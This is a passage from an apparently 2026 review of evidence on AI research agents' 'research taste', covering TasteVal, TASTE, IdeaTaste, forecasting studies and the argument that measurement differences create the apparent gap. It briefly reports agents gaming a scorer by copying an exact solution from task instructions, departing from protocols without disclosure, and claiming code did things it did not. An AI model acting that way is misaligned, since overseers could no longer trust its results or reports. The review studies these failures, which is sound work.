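| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
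| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

This is the best evidence that agents are acquiring at least part of research taste. The experts matched o1's final score with only about 7% of the computing it used. Less than two years later, a model working with the same Coder was beating the best of them on average.

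The exact figure is less certain. A model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a different set of eight tasks could produce a different average. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks, although scoring every model on the other seven barely changes its multiplier (2.25). The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so neither model has clearly beaten the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any single model's result.

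In that trend, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). But final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

The two rates are compatible because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Suppose that, late in a project, each doubling of computing adds 0.1 to the score. A model that is always 0.1 ahead of the expert will then reach any given score with half the computing, and a model that is 0.2 ahead will need only a quarter. More generally, if a doubling adds b to the score, a lead of L gives a multiplier of

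2^(L/b).

Steady gains in the score therefore make the multiplier grow exponentially, and the results look much like this. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by about 13% while the compute multiplier nearly tripled.

The fast trend thus measures the computing power that better choices save, which matters a great deal to a company short of GPUs. It does not show that models' ideas become twice as good every three months. Measured by final results, the best models are slightly ahead of the best experts and improving at a steadier pace.

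### What the models still do badly

Newer models are better at continuing to make progress. Older ones such as o1 often found one workable solution and then just adjusted its numerical settings. After the first 30 hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved on their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

This may not contradict the shadow evaluations, in which agents gave up on open questions with days to spare, because TasteVal's software keeps a Researcher working until it has used up its budget. A model that tends to quit early could therefore still do well on TasteVal.

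Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because training involves random choices that depend on a number called the seed. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

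Skipping this check can easily mislead a researcher. Suppose each useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement through luck. After 20 such changes, the chance that at least one has looked like an improvement is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A researcher who keeps every apparent improvement will eventually build on some that aren't real.

The agents in the shadow evaluations made the opposite mistake when they abandoned ideas after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. In both cases, the agent misjudged how much it could learn from a single result. This weakness probably lowers TasteVal scores only slightly, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with little noise in the scoring and agents can soon run another experiment after a bad one. A false lead would waste more time in a project where each experiment takes a week.

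Fable 5.1 also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled an experiment because the idea looked unpromising. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per run, roughly twice as many as Fable 5.1. The model therefore won with fewer, larger steps, which could reflect good planning, but bundling makes it harder to stop a bad idea partway through.

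A separate test asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given each experiment's description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' errors with the error from simply guessing that the score would stay the same, and with an estimate of the error that random variation makes unavoidable. Models have moved about half of the way from the first to the second. At the current rate they would be 90% of the way there by October 2030, which is far slower than the progress measured by the compute multiplier.

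### The choice of problem

TasteVal covers only the lower levels of direction choice, so a model can beat the expert baseline without being able to tell an important problem from a trivial one. The clean score also helps the models, since the multiplier roughly halved when two models were tested without it.

Jaffe and Sherburn say this too, and their forecasts show how much depends on the missing part. They put their results into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI development might speed up. Some simulations end in a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The share of simulations with this outcome rises from 51% to 88% when the model uses the faster growth measured on TasteVal.

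That calculation assumes that models are improving as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. Nothing in TasteVal supports this, and Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems, that would limit how much a company gains from their other improvements.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that agents match people on broad research directions but fall far behind on concrete approaches. It compared models' research proposals with what people in the same fields went on to publish. The result is surprising if one expects broad choices to be the hardest. However, a broad direction may be easy to guess from recent papers, and matching what a field does next is different from choosing what it should do.

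The companies' own use of agents does not yet show agents taking over these choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts text from its researchers' coding agents by type of work. Every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The share of text is a poor measure of who decides, though. Choosing an experiment takes one sentence and running it may take thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. How often people intervene may be a better measure. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have corrected the agent's direction, and others may only have fixed a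 bug.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The plan allows about eighteen months between the two. A company that expected a lag would plan this way, but a target is not evidence that it will be met.

### Training a model to forecast which idea will win

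If taste is an ordinary skill, deliberate training should improve it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested this for one narrow part of taste. They gave a model a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, and asked which would score higher on a particular benchmark.

The examples came from public leaderboards for language processing, which record how well published methods perform. Mule and colleagues used language models to extract a description of each idea from its paper, leaving out results and names, and checked the test examples by hand. This produced 11,488 pairs, and they kept 869 of them for testing.

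Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 20% before training, or 25% when it reasoned first. After training on the labelled pairs, it scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much more powerful general model that had no such training.

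Models can clearly be taught some kind of forecasting ability with few resources. But the trained model may have learned which types of method tend to do well on each leaderboard, which is less useful than scientific judgement. Although the test ideas were new to it, they came from the same years as the training ideas and from many of the same leaderboards.

When Mule and colleagues tested the same trained model in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored only 46%, about the same as GPT-5. That was still far better than the untrained model, so part of what it had learned transferred, but it no longer beat a strong general model.

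Another shortcut is to pick the newer idea, since methods on a leaderboard usually improve over time. Mule and colleagues removed the dates, but the techniques mentioned in a description can still reveal its age. Most of the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. This shortcut would not help a researcher choose between two new ideas.

The group also trained versions that had to give reasons before answering. One of these scored highest on the other fields (49%) and on another team's test set (67%). Yet its reasons became shorter and more superficial during training, and it sometimes called an idea better because it was "more recent" even when the description gave no date. A model can evidently learn to forecast well without learning to explain its forecasts, which would make it hard for a researcher to know when to trust it.

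That other test set came from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which had earlier compared a trained model with people. Its system, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool that looks up related papers, was right on 64.4% of pairs of ideas in language processing, compared with 48.9% for human experts. The test pairs were published after the cut-off date of the model's original training data, so it is unlikely to have memorized the results.

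But the experts did no better than chance, so beating them took only modest skill. Either nobody can tell much about an idea from a written description, or researchers' taste depends on things a description leaves out, such as how a first small experiment behaves. If the second explanation is right, forecasting from descriptions captures only part of what good researchers do. Forecasting could still save money, because an agent that produces hundreds of ideas could use a forecaster that is right 64% of the time to decide which to test first.

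A model can learn from leaderboards which method wins on a stated problem, but not which problems are worth stating. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations to try to get closer to teaching models to choose problems. They pair papers from the same field and year, one with far more citations than the other, and train a model to predict which was cited more. They then use this model's predictions as the reward for training a second model to propose ideas.

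Citations at least reflect what other researchers found worth building on, and millions of papers have them. But researchers also cite papers because the topic is fashionable or the dataset is convenient, and a model trained on citations would learn to favour those papers too. Citations also take years to build up, so the model would learn which problems mattered several years ago. In AI research, many of those problems have since been solved or abandoned.

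## The case that the measurements produce the gap

People who say agents lack research taste and people who say agents are acquiring it both assume that the gap exists, or did until recently. A third position doubts this. It holds that agents look better at execution than at choosing directions mainly because researchers measure the two abilities differently. The argument runs roughly as follows:

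Premise 1: A program usually scores execution, on tasks that evaluators chose because a program can score them.

Premise 2: Experts usually grade direction choice, and they compare the agent's work with strong human work.

The third premise is that results from such different tests do not share a scale, so subtracting one result from the other does not give the difference between the abilities.

The likely measurement errors mostly widen the apparent gap between how well agents execute research and how well they choose it. Contamination raises execution scores. Unequal human baselines make agents look better at execution and worse at choosing directions. Poor scaffolds and lost coherence on long projects make sound judgement look bad. Evaluators who ignore the base rate of failure also mistake ordinary failures for evidence of poor taste.

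Conclusion: A gap could appear even if agents were equally good at both.

No single author seems to defend the whole argument, and several who supply a premise think that agents' judgement really is poor. Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, accept that program-scored tests and expert grading might give systematically different pictures of progress, but still conclude that agents struggle with open-ended research. They can consistently hold both views because the argument's conclusion is only that the gap could come from measurement.

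### A gap between equal abilities

An example with invented numbers shows how measurement could produce the gap. Suppose an agent is exactly as good as the median expert at executing research and choosing directions. In a fair contest against a randomly chosen expert, it would win half the time at each.

The execution test compares it with experts who had to hurry, and it wins 60% of the contests. The direction test compares its choices with those behind accepted conference papers, and it wins 10%. In the earlier notation, E and D are both 50, the execution error e is +10 and the direction error d is −40:

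measured gap = (50 + 10) − (50 − 40) = 50 percentage points.

If the true gap is zero, neither test has to be very unfair to produce the measured gap. If the experts' results follow a bell curve, hurrying has to lower them by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The accepted papers have to be about 1.3 standard deviations better than the median expert's work, which is plausible for papers that passed a selective review.

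Swapping the baselines for ideas and experiments would reverse the gap. If the agent's experiments had to match those in accepted papers, while its ideas only had to beat ones that experts wrote in a hurry, the same agent would seem to choose research well and execute it poorly.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a condition impairs one mental ability more than another. A test that separates people well tends to show a larger deficit than one on which everybody scores about the same, even if the condition affects both abilities equally. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, a study of schizophrenia, therefore compared how much real variation between people each of its tests measured. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* multiplied the variance of scores on each of two memory tests by that test's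 reliability, and checked that the products did not differ significantly.

The equivalent for agents would be to give one group of experts both an execution test and a direction test, and measure how widely their scores vary on each. Evaluators could then see where the agent falls among those experts on both tests. TasteVal's experts only chose experiments, and the only human entries in the shadow evaluations were the original papers.

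### When execution was the weak side

As recently as 2025, Zhu, Xie and colleagues described the opposite gap. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, they argued that AI systems could already produce highly novel ideas but could not carry out the experiments to verify them.

Zhu and colleagues gathered published benchmark results. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of MLE-bench's competitions. On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, o1 scored 26%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the credit for running the code successfully. GPT-4o reached 55.56% on the medium level of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Zhu and colleagues also had an AI reviewer assess 28 papers written by five AI systems, and the reviewer found experimental weaknesses in every one.

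The same reviewer had concerns about novelty in 25 of the 28 papers, which fits poorly with the claim that ideas were AI's strength. That claim relied partly on work by Si and colleagues, in which experts judged AI ideas to be more novel than human ones before anyone had tried them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas led the human ones on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, before researchers carried them out. Afterwards the AI ideas trailed, 4.13 to 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.

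Execution scores have risen sharply since then. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, a public leaderboard for the benchmark's hardest level, declared CORE-Bench solved after Claude Opus 4.5 ran in a better scaffold and a few grading errors were corrected. In the METR run logs collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, Opus 4.5 has a success rate of about 62% and Opus 4.6 about 97%.

Agents' improvement at execution could explain the reversal by itself. But the standard for ideas also became stricter, moving from experts' impressions of untested proposals to comparisons with finished papers. The history is consistent both with a swap of opponents, as in the hypothetical example, and with agents simply having learned to run experiments. It gives reason to distrust diagnoses that rest on mismatched tests, but it can't show which explanation is right.

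### Grading execution by human standards

If different graders produce the gap, execution should look worse when people grade it by professional standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. Four maintainers, who decide which changes such projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

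METR made that adjustment by having the maintainers review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. Agents scored 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests before the adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it, a reduction of nearly a third.

The rest is not necessarily due to a lack of ability. METR points out that human developers can usually revise their work after feedback, whereas the agents had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

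Scientists have been at least as hard to satisfy. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, using directions that the original authors had proposed. Even with the direction chosen for them, the agents wrote unreliable and incomplete papers. *Beyond Execution* (2026) audited 30 attempts to reproduce benchmark experiments and checked whether the agent had followed the protocol, since code can run without errors and still do the wrong experiment. It classed 53.3% as incomplete. In 20%, the agent departed from the protocol without saying so, for example by cutting the number of training steps.

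Execution thus looks much weaker when it gets the kind of scrutiny that direction choice usually gets. But *Into the Unknown* attributes the failures to lenient checking, too little backtracking and agents' habit of narrowing their own tasks. These are close to the faults in the shadow evaluations, so someone who believes in the gap could reply that the scientists had again found poor judgement, this time during execution.

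Using one judge for all parts of a project should reduce the problem of mismatched scales. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* for 800 runs on tasks from seven scientific fields. An AI judge, which they had checked against human experts, read each run's code, logs and report. Only 7.9% of the 12,712 failures it recorded were engineering problems such as crashes. The other 92.1% were failures they call cognitive, including unsupported claims, shallow reasoning and shortcuts.

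This is evidence against the artifact view, though weaker than the percentages make it seem. Only 7 of the 45 kinds of failure on the judge's list counted as engineering, so engineering would have made up about 16% of the total if every kind had been equally common. Many of the cognitive failures also belong to execution as defined here. In 72.1% of runs, for example, the code did not do what the agent had said it would. Without human runs for comparison, we also can't tell whether people's failures would divide differently.

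Fei and colleagues also give reasons to doubt high execution scores. They argue that benchmarks that supply a ready-made computing environment "make execution look solved" because they remove the stage where engineering failures concentrate. A scoring program can also give an agent credit for work it never did. In one run, the agent was supposed to learn to solve an equation from example data. Instead, it found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that, achieving almost no error without any training.

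### Grading direction choice by an easier standard

An easier standard makes agents' research look better. The shadow evaluations ended in two rejections, but the reviewers found a few minor results of interest. In the Personas project, the agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. Before the runs, the project's collaborators gave a median probability of 60% that the agents would meet this easier standard, twice their estimate for a weak accept.

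Kirgis and colleagues counted the engineering as a success because the agents completed it, while the research had to be good enough for a top conference. Even within one study, then, part of the contrast may come from this difference in standards.

The size of the measured gap also depends on how much of a proposal graders assess. In *IdeaTaste*, agents' proposals shared a human paper's problem and reasons far more often than its method. A grader who assessed only the choice of problem would therefore report a smaller gap than one who assessed the whole proposal.

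Pass/fail verdicts can also hide improvement, according to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post that tests 12 models on reproducing an AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The post suggests that the same could be happening with research ideas, with each generation of models getting closer to useful ideas but still falling short. This is a reason to distrust claims that taste is not improving, but it does not make the current gap any smaller, and the example tests execution.

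### Clear and unclear feedback

Agents may do well when they can quickly check whether they are getting closer to the goal and badly when they can't, regardless of whether the task is to execute research or to choose its direction.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues for a similar divide within software engineering. It estimates agents' time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that they complete in half of their attempts. The horizon seemed to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's usual tasks. On the easy-to-check tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep revising its work to do better on them, so a bad decision does little lasting damage. However, the essay calls agents' taste and judgement "quite bad" in many domains, and attributes most of the 20-fold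 difference to the tasks and to real limits on what agents can do.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) provides similar evidence from science. The agents had to track an animal's body without correct answers to check their results against. They made many attempts and looked at images of intermediate results, but their scores did not reliably improve.

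Jaffe and Sherburn ran the closest test for direction choice, using "messy" variants of four TasteVal tasks. The model still proposed experiments, but it could no longer see the validation data, its scores or the scoring function, and was told only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 104%, so the data are compatible with a huge loss or with none. The experts had also worked with the scores, which makes the comparison unfair to the models. If experts without scores needed 1/r times as much computing, the fair multiplier for Opus 5.0 would be about

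0.54 ÷ r.

If the experts needed no more computing, r is 1 and the model is about half as efficient as they are. If they needed twice as much, r is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.08, almost its original value. Nobody has measured r, so the experiment suggests that models depend on clear feedback, but it isn't evidence that they depend on it more than people do.

The existing results can be sorted by ability and by feedback:

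| | Clear feedback | Unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Opus 4.6 succeeds in about 97% of RE-Bench runs | Agents fall short of scientists' standards in *Into the Unknown* |
| Direction choice | Opus 5.5 beats the best experts on TasteVal | Opus 4.8 produces two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations |

The columns differ more than the rows, as expected if feedback matters most. But the models and fields differ from cell to cell, and people graded both results in the right column while programs scored both in the left. The table therefore can't separate the effect of feedback from that of strict human graders. The messy variants can, because a program still did the scoring and the only change was how much of the score the model could see, so if the drop in those runs is real, strict human graders did not cause it.

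Even if the gap depends on whether a task gives feedback, agents still have a real weakness. Choosing a research problem almost never comes with a score, so an agent that needs one will choose badly. Working without a score also takes research taste, because the agent has to decide what to measure. In almost every messy run, the models built their own test sets to measure progress. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems to have made the better choice about what to measure.

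### What the artifact view must show

Measurement errors can explain the whole gap only if they are large enough and point in the right direction, which in the earlier notation means that e − d equals the measured gap. Errors that make agents' choices look better than they are, such as those from TasteVal's unusually clean feedback, count against this explanation.

In the hypothetical example, contamination that inflated every execution score by 10 points would explain only 10 of the gap's 50 points. The other 40 come from comparing the agent's choices with accepted papers. If all the errors together came to 30 points, agents would still be 20 points worse at choosing directions than at execution.

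## How agents do when their judgement is tested apart from execution

If agents choose badly only because they lose track of long projects or work in poor scaffolds, they should choose well in short tests. For example, a model might read two research proposals and pick the better one, without having to write code or keep track of a deadline. Such tests remove two suspected sources of d, the error in measuring direction choice.

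Somebody still has to decide which proposal is better. No program can compute that, so researchers use substitutes: expert preferences, the results of running the experiment, what other people go on to study, or citation counts. With any of these, a sensible choice can count as a mistake.

### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for short empirical projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

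Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Confidence and discussion improved agreement only in combination. Strongly confident researchers' agreement with others rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, no better than before.

The comparison was always with researchers from outside the discussion, so the rise to 68% did not come from two people persuading each other. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests the conversation itself helped. However, the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons.

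The low starting figure doesn't necessarily mean that good judgement doesn't exist. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had a model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them someone had misread the proposal, in 6% both people found the text confusing, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can correct these problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Those questions have right answers, though nobody knows them yet. But in 21% the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and no experiment could show which of them was right.

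Baig and colleagues limited the benchmark to pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often a proposal could recur, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Among the 19 models tested, agreement ranged from 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks, scored 51% and 48%.

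Since the answers are opinions, some are probably wrong. This lowers everyone's score, but it can't by itself put models behind people. Let a be the chance that the benchmark's answer is the truly better proposal, and p the chance that a given model or researcher picks the better one. If their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), which can be rearranged as

agreement − ½ = 2(a − ½)(p − ½).

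Wrong answers therefore shrink everyone's distance from chance by the same factor. Fable 5 scored 10 points above chance and the researchers scored 27 points above it, so Fable 5's true margin above chance would be a little over a third of theirs for any value of a.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Researchers who read the same papers and work in the same places may share opinions that have little to do with merit. If so, they would agree more often without being right more often, and a model without those opinions would look worse. All ten researchers came from two organisations, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

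Experts can also be poor judges of which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, human experts performed at chance level when predicting which of two ideas would score higher, although each prediction combined the views of five experts who had together spent over 45 minutes on it. The 45 pairs were deliberately hard, and the experts were not asked which idea was more worth pursuing. Nobody has run the TASTE proposals, so we don't know whether the researchers' preferences would do better.

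### How large the gap with experts is

The difference between 60% and 77% is uncertain. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models all guessed, the best would score nearly 60% on average, by a rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky.

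The instructions told raters to judge a proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question that had prompted it, but models often rewarded the better answer. This caused many of Fable 5's misses. On the 18 pairs where both proposals responded to the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers only 31% of the time, or 47% when the question was hidden. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, it agreed with them 69% of the time with the questions visible, compared with 76% for researchers.

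Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each. Removing the pairs that contain them leaves 52. On those, Fable 5 scored up to 62% and researchers about 70%. Neither subset is large enough to establish a difference of seven or eight points. The gap is clearer for most of the other models. Opus 5, for example, scored only 52% on the 74 pairs from different questions.

Fable 5's misses may partly reflect a difference in how much weight it and the researchers gave to importance and novelty. Baig and colleagues asked models separately which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's importance ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences but only 0.23 with the researchers'. Its novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.12 with its own preferences and 0.36 with the researchers'. These ratings apparently captured something the researchers valued, but novelty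 had little influence on Fable 5's own preferences. Whether that is bad taste depends on how much novelty should count.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that only the humans could talk to each other. The person who replied granted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had no web search, so neither side had given a considered opinion. *TASTE* therefore tests quick first impressions, which matter more for sorting hundreds of ideas than for choosing one that a team will spend four months on.

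In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection of projects for Anthropic's fellowship programme. The selectors did not realise that a model had written them. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are too few for a general conclusion, but the 37th place suggests that a model can produce at least an ordinary proposal when people help with the selection.

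### What happened when every experiment ran

Running the experiments that agents propose should test their judgement more firmly than opinion does. Kanke did this in October 2026 with six models and seven recent papers on language processing. Each agent read a paper and its code and proposed five small experiments. For each experiment, it set a threshold for the result, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the probability of passing it, then ranked the five. A separate agent attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU.

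The models worked alone and in teams, and proposed 415 experiments, all but three of which produced a result. Three models audited the other 412, while two models searched for earlier work. They judged 194 experiments sound, valuable and new. About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models met that standard, so agents can propose plenty of reasonable experiments, but it is less clear that they know which of their own ideas are best.

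An agent's top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did almost as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

These results don't prove that the agents lack taste, since a good researcher might think of the best idea first, leaving little for a later ranking to add. However, the agents seem to have started with the obvious experiments. When Kanke had models list follow-up experiments from the paper alone, the lists included 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The auditors also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, which may explain why the writing order did so well.

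The agents' forecasts were more informative than their rankings. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as well as the agent, so the agent's time with the code and the literature had not measurably improved its forecasts.

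Even with results in hand, it is not obvious which choice was right. Agents' first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. Favouring experiments that are likely to pass may sound sensible, but an experiment teaches most when its result is in doubt. If p is the probability of passing, the expected information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An experiment with even odds yields 1 bit and one with a 90% chance of passing yields 0.47.

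Experiments that miss their threshold can still be useful, and reviewers found informative evidence in half of the sound ones that did. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter thresholds and passed 25% of them in sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But the two GPT models proposed two-thirds of the experiments that reviewers rated as both non-obvious and going beyond the paper, so judging models by how many thresholds they pass would penalise them.

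The standard in this study therefore still depends on the opinions of models. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test. The agents knew that every experiment would run, which gave them little reason to rank carefully. Since no people did the task, the study can't show that agents rank their ideas worse than researchers, many of whom might also fail to improve on the first idea they wrote down.

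Some of the weakness may come from a lack of experience. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests how well models predict the measured results of over 2,600 experiments on training and running language models. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its predicted ranking and the real one by 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could help more than switching to another model or reasoning for longer. When agents could select only a fixed number of experiments, knowledge from the same setting raised the best improvement they found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

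An expert who has watched hundreds of experiments fail knows a lot that never appears in papers. A comparison between that expert and a model that has read only a description therefore partly measures what each of them knows. Giving the model a laboratory's records might narrow the gap without any change in the model.

### Matching what researchers did next

A third way to grade a choice is to check whether other researchers later made it. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues gave agents running on six models a snapshot of the literature in four areas of AI research, taken at the end of 2025. The agents searched it and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

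A model reduced each paper and proposal to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded which parts at least one of them shared. Each part has the weight −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more. In code generation, 24.7% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4.2% share an approach, so the weights are about 2.0 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach.

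By this measure, even human papers matched one another at a rate of only 11% to 14%, depending on the area. The agents averaged 18% of that rate, or roughly 2%. A group of 300 proposals has fewer chances to match than thousands of papers, so Zhong and colleagues enlarged the groups for two models to the size of the human literature. Matching still levelled off well below the human rate.

Their conclusion that agents fall behind on approaches rather than directions holds for broad labels but not for specific problems. In one area, agents that could see each other's proposals covered most of the tasks and most of the methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. In code generation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an assigned topic matched 1.6% of the human papers' problems and 0.1% of their approaches, which is about 7% and 3% of the human level. It did worse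 on approaches, but it was far behind on problems too. Llama 4 Scout, the other model with a published breakdown, was at roughly a third of the human level on every part.

Low matching does not by itself imply low quality, as Zhong and colleagues accept in their appendix. Fashion, funding and the available data all influence what a field does next. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, yet expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution.

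To find out whether agents' unmatched ideas were overlooked opportunities or just weak, they gave 192 documents to eleven reviewers without revealing the source. Half were proposals and half were 2026 papers. Half of each group had a counterpart on the other side and half had none. Two reviewers scored each document, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall rating |
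|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 69.0 | 74.5 | 50.0 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 54.2 | 66.2 | 39.2 |
| Papers without a match | 72.4 | 76.3 | 49.0 |
| Proposals without a match | 46.6 | 61.5 | 37.9 |

Papers score 15 points higher than proposals on expected success among matched documents, and 26 points higher among unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues take this wider gap as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker rather than overlooked. But nearly a third of the widening comes from unmatched papers scoring better than matched ones, and the gap in overall rating is 11 points in both groups.

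The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and may have expected less of the proposals as a result. The papers describe work that somebody had already finished and thought worth releasing, which should make it seem more likely to succeed. Even so, the unmatched proposals were probably somewhat weaker on average, but they could include a few excellent ideas, which may be all a field needs.

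Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models. Newer models did not match more human ideas than older ones, but this doesn't show that taste has stopped improving, because how often ideas matched diverged from how good they were.

### Citations and the authors' own plans

In *TastyBench* (2025), Mahajan and colleagues used citations to test models' research judgement. They collected papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and kept 38 that proposed new methods for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these papers by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months. Models then read short descriptions of two papers at a time and recommended which project to pursue.

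Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting citations from a description. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help, and neither did telling the models that only citations mattered. That instruction should have raised their scores if they had simply been aiming at something more worthwhile than citations. They evidently couldn't predict citations from a description, though they might still have been able to recognise good research.

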